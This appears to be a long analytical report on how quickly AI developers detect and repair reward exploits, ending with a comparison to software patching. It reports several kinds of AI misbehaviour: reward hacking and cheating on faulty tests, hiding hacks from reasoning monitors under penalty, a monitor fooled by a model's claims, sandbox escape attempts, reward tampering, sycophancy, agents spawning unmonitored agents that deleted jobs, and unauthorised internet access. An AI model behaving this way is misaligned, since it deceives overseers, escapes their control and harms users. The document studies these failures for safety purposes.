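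Removing the environment is faster than fixing it, and sensible if other environments teach the same skills. But the model then never fails by using the exploit, so nothing in particular discourages it from trying the exploit elsewhere. In the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a habit learned at some obstacles spread to others. An exploit could similarly persist in other environments after its original one is removed.

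### Going back or stopping

Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026, partly because the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" and partly because it kept gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic traced the notes to environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer. It returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments so that the model would not learn these habits again.

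Changing the environments is essential. Suppose the developers of the invented run go back three days, or 72 steps, from step 100, which reduces the exploit's share from 13% to 0.4%. If they don't change the environment, the share will be back at about 13% after another 72 steps.

Developers may not need to return to an earlier checkpoint once they have fixed the environment. If the odds of the exploit then shrink at 0.117 per step, the rate implied by the coding experiment of Beigi and colleagues, the exploit's share falls from 13% to 0.4% in about 31 steps of further training. In general, if the odds grow at a rate ρ before the fix and shrink at a rate δ after it, undoing n steps of growth takes nρ/δ steps. This is less than n whenever the exploit fades faster than it spread, and the model also learns other things during those steps.

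Returning to an earlier checkpoint can help because a model may still understand an exploit it rarely uses, and the share of exploited attempts doesn't measure that understanding. After Beigi and colleagues repaired their tests, hacking became rare, but the model still understood the exploit and took it up again much faster when the flaw returned. A checkpoint from before the model understood the exploit would not have this weakness. Understanding can come well before frequent use, so the last checkpoint with little visible hacking might not be early enough, since the model may have been about to start.

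Going back also makes sense when a habit has spread so widely that developers can't tell which environments to fix. For example, notes to an imaginary reviewer appeared in tasks other than the ones where the model had learned to write them.

Stopping the run keeps the lag in steps from growing, though the lag in hours continues until the repair is done. In the earlier timeline, the team notices the exploit at hour 72, when its share is about 3.5%, and needs another 28 hours to confirm it and repair the proxy. The share rises to 13% if the run continues during those hours. Stopping the run keeps the share at about 3.5% but leaves the computers idle for 28 hours.

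Developers can sometimes pause only the dangerous part of training. After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for pre-release models for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch models that probed or escaped their test systems. By the end of August, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review before they could restart, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

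### Penalizing the behaviour

Developers can add a penalty during a run without changing the environment. A monitor, often another language model, reads each attempt and lowers the reward if it detects an exploit.

Suppose the monitor catches four in five uses of the exploit, and a caught attempt earns 0 instead of 1. The exploit then earns 0.2 on average. If honest attempts at the same task succeed 10% of the time, they earn 0.1 on average, so training still favours the exploit. If a caught attempt instead earns −1, the exploit's average drops to −0.6 and its use should decline.

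This works only if the misses are random. Otherwise, training against an imperfect monitor can hide the exploit instead of removing it. Suppose the monitor always catches an open version of the exploit, which makes up 5% of attempts, and never catches a disguised version, which makes up 0.1%. The penalty eliminates the open version, but the disguised one still earns the full reward. At the invented run's spread rate, it reaches 5% of attempts in about 79 steps. The exploit is then as common as before, but the monitor no longer detects it.

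Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of hacking, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

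If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who searched the reasoning for words about hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. This comparison involves only two runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

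One precaution is to let monitors read the reasoning but keep their verdicts on it out of the reward. This is hard to guarantee. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, but found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. It adapted the design of its new classifier for risky training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

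Penalties on the model's actions have problems too. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments on hacking in production environments, penalties from a classifier proved brittle, according to a summary by Particle News. Changing the prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, worked better. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment at the end of training was roughly 75–90% lower, probably because a model that has permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with breaking rules.

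IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation in training Claude. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarizes a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. Inoculation can therefore limit how much of what a model learns from an exploit carries over to other situations, but it does not repair the proxy. A model that passes nearly every task by cheating still gets little practice at the real work.

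### When exploits arrive faster than repairs

A team that knows how to repair every exploit can still fall behind. According to an account Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, the company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. It then began to build monitoring tools, which grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of all environments before and during training runs.

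By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than ever, and its vetting could not keep up. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

With such a mismatch, the wait for a repair keeps growing. Suppose that 12 exploits arrive each day and reviewers can repair 10, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by two a day. After t days it contains 2t exploits, so a new one waits 2t/10, or t/5, days for repair to begin. The table's figures hold if the team flags each exploit at its first use and the exploit then spreads as in the invented run.

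| Day the exploit arrives | Exploits ahead of it | Wait (days) | Share of attempts when its turn comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 40 | 4 | 11% |
| 30 | 60 | 6 | 57% |
| 40 | 80 | 8 | 94% |

The lag keeps growing even though the reviewers are as fast on day 40 as on day 10 and detection is instant throughout. The mean wait is three days for exploits that arrive in the first 30 days and six days for those that arrive in the first 60, so a team that plans around last month's average will always underestimate the lag.

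Raising capacity to exactly 12 repairs a day would not be enough if exploits arrive irregularly, because reviewers can't use a quiet day to repair exploits that nobody has found yet. If arrivals and repair times both vary at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to completed repair as 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of repairs the team can make per day and λ is the number of arrivals per day. A little spare capacity shortens this time a great deal. With 12 arrivals a day, the average is two days at a capacity of 12.5, one day at 13 and half a day at 14.

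In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month and overhauled the software behind them. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which includes safeguards against accidental training on reasoning. Environment owners used the time to test and fix their environments. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every fixed environment had to pass it before entering another training run. During the freeze, the company flagged more than a tenth of its production environments. Some allowed reward hacking, while others had broken tasks or wrong settings, and Anthropic put them back into use only after fixing them.

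In the example with 12 arrivals and 10 repairs, a freeze that stopped all arrivals on day 30 would let reviewers clear the backlog of 60 in six days. If both rates then returned to their old values, the backlog would again grow by two a day. A freeze has a lasting effect only if the team uses it to reduce the number of flawed environments or to speed up their repair. Anthropic's specification and the owners' testing could reduce the number. But the account gives no arrival or repair rates, so an outsider can't tell whether the queue is now stable. In its later assessment of the year's security incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove bad environments.

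Reviewers can also shorten a queue by dismissing flags without repairing anything. Anthropic's own reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, though Anthropic does not say whether overload was the reason. Suppose reviewers work faster and close all 12 flags a day, half of the flags are real, and reviewers wrongly dismiss one real flag in ten. The queue stays short, but in 30 days about 18 flawed environments go back into training, and the search for each flaw has to start again.

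Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria alone would take more of the reviewers' time and lengthen the queue, but fewer false alarms would leave them more time for real problems.

A team that can't keep up can still choose which exploits wait. If four of the 12 daily arrivals spread quickly, reviewers can take those first and let the slower eight form the backlog. They can also suspend every flagged environment until someone has reviewed it. The model then loses some practice, but this is usually less harmful than weeks of training on an exploit.

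### What unrepaired exploits can teach

Anthropic trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger ones, on 80 of its real environments to see what might have happened without its repairs. Models had hacked some of these environments in actual training runs, and quality reviews had found the others hackable. The researchers then tested the model in simulations, some based on the security incidents of 2026, where another language model generated the results of every action.

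The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated computer systems inside and outside the company. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The researchers ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several publicly available Claude models, and none misbehaved as much.

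The model had learned something broader than 80 separate tricks. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it forms an idea of its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Fixing a test file would remove one opportunity for such a model, but the model would keep looking for others. This is a reason to count what a model learns during a long correction lag as part of the harm, along with the wasted attempts.

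Yet the model still appeared aligned in many situations. A general automated audit did not detect the change and scored the model slightly better overall than before. The model behaved normally when it saw no sign of a reward, and it showed no inclination to pursue rewards beyond the task. When it judged its own cheating from outside the task, it correctly called it reward hacking. But impossible tasks raised its rate of hacking from 37% to 97%. To know whether a repair has worked, developers therefore need tests with a visible grader and tasks that have no honest solution.

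Training on 80 flawed environments exposes a model to flawed rewards much more than a single missed exploit in a varied production run would, so the experiment does not measure how much harm one long lag would do. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the flaws it missed may have contributed to the ones that occurred, but it does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

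Some of the damage may be reversible. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. However, Particle News reports that in MacDiarmid and colleagues' earlier experiments, reinforcement learning from human feedback improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned when it wrote code or acted as an agent.

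## Finding and fixing exploits after release

An exploit that survives training is released with the model, and some of the harm then falls on customers and outsiders. Developers can rarely tell when a model first used an exploit after release, but they know when they released the model. The table below therefore starts from first exposure, the date when people or outside systems could first encounter the fault. First use may come later, so the time from exposure to repair is an upper limit on the correction lag.

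Anthropic's cases are exploits only in a loose sense. Two were gaps in safeguards or access controls, and the others happened in tests that accidentally had internet access. This section includes them because somebody had to discover each fault before anyone could fix it.

| Case | First exposure | Detection | Repair | People or systems exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 (old version restored) | Unknown; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users |
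| Goblins in ChatGPT | Unknown, by November 2025 | November 2025 for the habit, unknown for its cause | Mid-March 2026, in part | Unknown |
| Cursor's two exploits | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, by March 2026 | Unknown |
| Missing bioweapon filters at Anthropic | May 2025 | Unknown | April 2026 | About 50,000 people |
| Misused access key at Anthropic | Unknown, several weeks before detection | April 2026 | Within 90 minutes of detection | A few contractors |
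| Anthropic test incident, early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Three other Anthropic test incidents | April 2026 for one, unknown for two | July 2026 | Unknown | 15 outside systems in one, unknown in two |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

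The update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a proxy for helpfulness that the model could also raise by agreeing with people. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

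Before the release, OpenAI's fixed test sets gave generally good results. So did an A/B test, in which the company compares the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery in particular, and no release test measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

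The A/B test was badly suited to catching this exploit because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just used as a reward signal. A model trained to raise a measure will usually do well on a test that uses the same measure. The testers' judgement was more useful because it did not depend on the clicks.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the old version back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later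 that day. The whole lag was about five days, including three for detection.

It helped that the flattery was obvious enough to cause widespread complaints, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes, and that OpenAI still had a better version to return to. But going back removed the symptom without repairing the proxy. OpenAI had to change how it collects and weighs feedback, and it gave no date for finishing that work. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a rule that behavioural problems can block a release even when the metrics look good, and an optional trial phase before some releases.

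### A reward for goblins

A less harmful habit, ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", lasted much longer. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the two words a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

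Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue to the cause. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI then compared training attempts that mentioned the creatures with attempts at the same tasks that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the attempts with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

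OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Reusing the model's answers probably contributed to this rise, since some that mentioned goblins became examples for later training and made the next model more likely to mention them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first clear sign of the habit. It says it found the reward after launching GPT-5.4 but does not give the date. The reward must have been in use for some time before November, since GPT-5.1 already had the habit.

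The repair came too late for the next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but it had to add an instruction to suppress them for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Nobody had much reason to trace the goblin habit quickly, so the case is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI would trace a dangerous one. But mentions of goblins are unusually easy to count, unlike, for example, a tendency to overstate confidence, which has no single word to search for.

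### Training on live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer directly on how customers react to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Daily Dose of DS dates the description to March 2026. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as the user types, had a shorter cycle. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

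Composer found at least two exploits. Composer has to make a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task then earns −0.4 on average, while making an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

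In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. This was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, since such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. The reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

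Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk when the whole product is open to exploitation, but also harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. Each attempted hack then amounts to a bug report. This seems right for broken tool calls, which annoy people immediately, but it is less convincing for exploits that users like. For example, users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it.

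A cycle of five hours is fast for a product but slow compared with laboratory training. If the log-odds of an exploit grew by 0.05 per update, as in the invented run, the exploit would take 138 updates to go from one attempt in 1,000 to half of all attempts. That is about 29 days at Cursor's pace, although each of Cursor's updates uses so much data that the exploit may grow faster per update. Jackson and colleagues give no dates for either exploit, so the actual lags are unknown.

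### Faults that lasted for months

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which Anthropic disclosed in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could have stopped someone dangerous.

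A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off the filters and the record of anything they would have caught, so reviewers had no warnings to follow up. The Next Web gives no separate date for the discovery, so the eleven months cover both detection and repair. Anthropic had published an earlier risk report in February, while the gap was open, that did not consider the feedback platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

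To check whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had a model read every message sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could do this search only because it had kept the conversations. The company concluded that it probably has more faults of this kind than it had thought.

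A few contractors on the same platforms also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic, which cut off the access within 90 minutes. If the lag is counted as those two weeks, the repair took less than half a percent of it.

Sometimes people discover a fault through the damage it causes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, describes an employee whose AI use was not monitored and who gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other unmonitored agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed the agents because the jobs were gone. A fault with no visible effect can last much longer. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out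 of its training data had failed for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

The incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real systems also took months to find. The earliest happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August, about seven months later, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each of the test runs involved took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a weekly review would usually have come after the run ended.

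Random monitoring was unlikely to catch the incidents. The blog rud.is reports that they all occurred in a part of Anthropic's traffic where its monitor read only 0.2%. If the monitor had picked whole runs at random, it would have had about a 1.4% chance of reading at least one of the seven runs.

Noticing a problem doesn't always start a repair either. According to a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed unauthorized communication by its models in late May 2026, but that people higher up never learned of its significance.

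On 10 September, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported on Anthropic's later scan of 481 million transcripts. The scan was designed to cover much more than cybersecurity tests, and included transcripts from training environments, many other evaluations and the logs of agents working for other agents. Claude reviewed whatever a first pass had flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is good evidence that it can find cases like them.

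But it looked only for internet access, so it provides no evidence about other exploits. A reviewing model can also be misled. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably.

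### Exploits that spread between agents

After deployment, an exploit can also spread between agents without further training. Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so they can copy an exploit that one of them finds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

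Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as treating the test inputs specially, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

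Agents working in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat.

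Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid describes no comparison group with an empty record in this experiment, so some of those agents may have cheated anyway. In another experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, apparently because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Experiments that showed agents the same cheat with different labels provide better evidence. Agents copied the cheat much less when the record marked it as rejected, but most of them still copied it.

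A likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows the reader how to pass the test. The table gives the results of other countermeasures, all with gpt-5.6-luna.

| Countermeasure | Agents who cheated without it | Agents who cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest agent's note in the shared record | 96% | 93% |
| One warning in the team chat | 76% | 15% |
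| Two warnings in the team chat | 76% | 3% |

The chat warnings in the table were about cheats with no label. Despite a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% after the automatic check had accepted it. Warnings therefore work much better when they come early. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would repair the proxy itself. No one has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would also help.

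Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. That is a spread rate of about 0.41 per round, which doubles the odds that an agent cheats in less than two rounds. An agent makes at most 20 tool calls in a round, so several rounds could easily pass before a person looks at the logs. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

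The cheating habit was easier to remove than one learned in training. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting new sessions may therefore stop much of the spread while developers repair the test.

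These speeds probably overstate the danger in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Agents would have less reason to copy a cheat when honest solutions can also pass, much as honest successes slow the spread of an exploit in training.

### Which cases become public

The lags in the first table range from days to most of a year, but their average would be misleading. A company that fixes an exploit within an hour may never mention it, and journalists have little reason to write about it. Suppose that a company has 90 exploits that last one day and 10 that last 100 days, and that the public hears about 1% of the short ones and half of the long ones. The true average lag is 10.9 days, but the average for the public cases is about 85 days.

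The list omits undetected exploits, which biases it in the other direction. An exploit that began in January 2026 and takes two years to find cannot appear in any list made in 2026. Recent exploits therefore seem to go undetected for less time, on average, than they will once the slower discoveries are added. Searches also tend to uncover cases in groups. Anthropic found its four test incidents in the summer of 2026 because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and without that search all four might still be unknown.

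The list also depends on which companies publish their failures. Anthropic accounts for most of the long lags in the table, but The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. The blogger thezvi found the Risk Report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst cases. At least one case is missing. Anthropic removed all details of an incident that Claude, which reviewed a draft, considered among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models.

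Public incident databases reflect what the press chooses to emphasize. The OECD's incident monitor covers the same report in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry that draws on a news article and leads with an unreleased model. Anyone using the entry's summary to count long detection lags would miss the eleven-month gap.

The cases are still good evidence that a capable developer can overlook a serious fault for months, since one example is enough. They are weaker evidence that detection usually takes longer than repair, because faults that are hard to detect are more likely to become news. A fairer estimate would require companies to search all their logs for one kind of failure and publish the dates of every case, including those repaired quickly. Anthropic's scan comes closest, but it covered one kind of failure at one company,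 and Anthropic did not say how many less serious cases it found.

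## What software patching shows about the race

The software industry has a much longer record of late repairs than AI developers do. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as read private files or run commands on someone else's computer. Several security companies publish how long attackers take to exploit flaws and how long maintainers take to repair them.

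### From flaw to patch

A programmer may introduce a flaw into a program years before anyone discovers it. A well-meaning discoverer normally tells the program's maintainers privately. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the discoverer by convention makes the flaw public after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers finish one sooner. A patch, which is a corrected version of the code, protects a computer only once the owner installs it. Attacks can start before the maintainers even know of the flaw.

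Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack comes first. Time-to-patch is the time until the patch is installed, measured from its release or from the flaw's detection on a particular owner's computers. Both depend heavily on the starting point chosen.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher discovers a flaw in a file-sharing program on day 0, and the details leak to the public on day 40. The first attack comes on day 50, and the maintainers release a patch on day 60. One company's scanner finds the flaw on its computers on day 70. Half of those computers have the patch by day 80, and the last one gets it on day 113.

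| Starting point | Time-to-exploit (days) | Time until half the computers have the patch | Time until all have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 50 | 80 | 113 |
| Public disclosure | 10 | 40 | 73 |
| Patch release | −10 | 20 | 53 |
| Detection by the company | −20 | 10 | 43 |

The attack came 10 days before the patch was released, the scanner detected the flaw 10 days after the release, and the company took another 43 days to finish patching. Attackers therefore had 63 days from the first attack to the last installation, which is the closest equivalent to a correction lag. Adding only the 10 days before the patch to the 43 days after detection gives 53, which omits the 10 days between release and detection.

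### Faster attacks and slower patching

The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant averages the time between a patch's release and the first known attack.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit (days) |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

The 2025 estimate comes from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, and the 2024 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). For the earlier years, three of the figures come from SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*, and the 44-day figure comes from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*.

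Owners, meanwhile, have become slower to patch. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time from detecting a flaw to fully patching it rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025. Organizations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws it examined from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains, down from 38% the year before.

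Verizon blames the growing number of flaws. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), by Verizon's data partner, the security company Qualys, gives more detailed figures. It counts each catalogued flaw on each machine as one record, and the number of records rose from 296 million to 527 million between the last two reporting years. Among the records that owners eventually closed, the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. But the share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%, and the share still open after a year rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's reviewers of training environments fell behind in the same way.

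Qualys' 9 days and Verizon's 43 can both be right. Qualys times each machine separately, and its median leaves out machines that nobody has fixed, while Verizon apparently measures the time until a flaw is fully patched. In the invented company, half of the computers had the patch 10 days after detection, but the last one didn't get it until day 43.

### What the averages leave out

Mandiant's averages cover only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Researchers and companies disclosed 48,172 new flaws in 2025. Qualys confirmed that 357 of them, or 0.74%, were open to remote attack, had working exploit code and were in active use by attackers. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a similar figure of 0.8%. Even among flaws from 2023 with public exploit code, 72% had no known attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking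 exploitation timelines*.

The average also mixes two kinds of attack. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch existed (zero-days) and 41 only afterwards (n-days). A change in this mix can move the average a lot. Suppose that attackers always use zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 40 days after it. If half of the flaws are zero-days, the mean is 5 days. If two-thirds are, it is about −7 days, although no attacker has become faster. The number of zero-days has not risen steadily, however: Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

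Recent averages also leave out slow attacks, much as the list of AI cases leaves out slow discoveries. Mandiant published its analysis of the 2023 flaws in October 2024, so for a flaw that became public in December 2023, it could include only attacks that began within ten months.

Averages and medians of owners' repair times can hide a long tail. Half of the eventual repairs of Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building web services, took no more than 49 days, but the mean was 266. Qualys therefore also measures exposure-days, the number of vulnerable machines multiplied by the days each one stays vulnerable. Its example is Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that let a specially prepared Word document run commands. The average affected organization had about 400 vulnerable machines and accumulated roughly 33,000 exposure-days. About 12,000 of these came in the 30 days when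 attackers had the exploit but the public did not know of the flaw. Another 6,200 came in the next 23 days, when most of the patching took place, and 14,600 came from machines that were still unpatched after that. Patching every machine on the day of disclosure would still have left more than a third of the exposure.

Many of these figures come from companies that sell protection. Qualys, which sells automated patching, reports that in 88% of 52 well-documented cases, owners on average patched more slowly than attackers struck. It acknowledges that the sample may lean towards high-profile flaws. Qualys also compares the average owner with the first attack anywhere, which may have had a single target. An owner can therefore patch months after the first attack without having been attacked.

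### Automatic updates and equipment patched by hand

Browsers and phones normally install patches automatically, but a router or a company server usually needs an engineer and scheduled downtime. Some of the delay in patching these machines is deliberate, because a faulty update can cause an outage.

In Qualys' data, the median repair time for employees' computers and the programs on them, where automatic patching is common, was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million recorded cases. But for a flaw in Cisco's network equipment, the median was 232 days. Attackers had started using that flaw 30 days before its disclosure.

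In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), a Qualys researcher relays Verizon's suggestion that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast people can do it. In each of the four years, about 60% of cases were still open a week after detection, despite new tools and stricter rules. But the large gap between laptops and routers suggests that the limit depends on how owners install patches and is not a fixed property of repair.

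Attackers have moved towards equipment that is harder to patch. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) reports that attacks on browsers and mobile devices declined that year, while business products' share of zero-days rose from 37% to 44%. Charrier and colleagues put the share at 48% for 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Google credited the fall in zero-days in 2024 to safer development practices and also saw a clear effect from built-in protections that make flaws harder to exploit. Automatic updates are probably not the main reason for the decline, since they can't stop an attack that comes before the patch.

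Routers and similar devices also tend to lack security monitoring, which delays detection as well as repair. Kutscher describes malware called BRICKSTORM that stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intrusion, they could no longer see how it had begun.

### What AI changed in 2026

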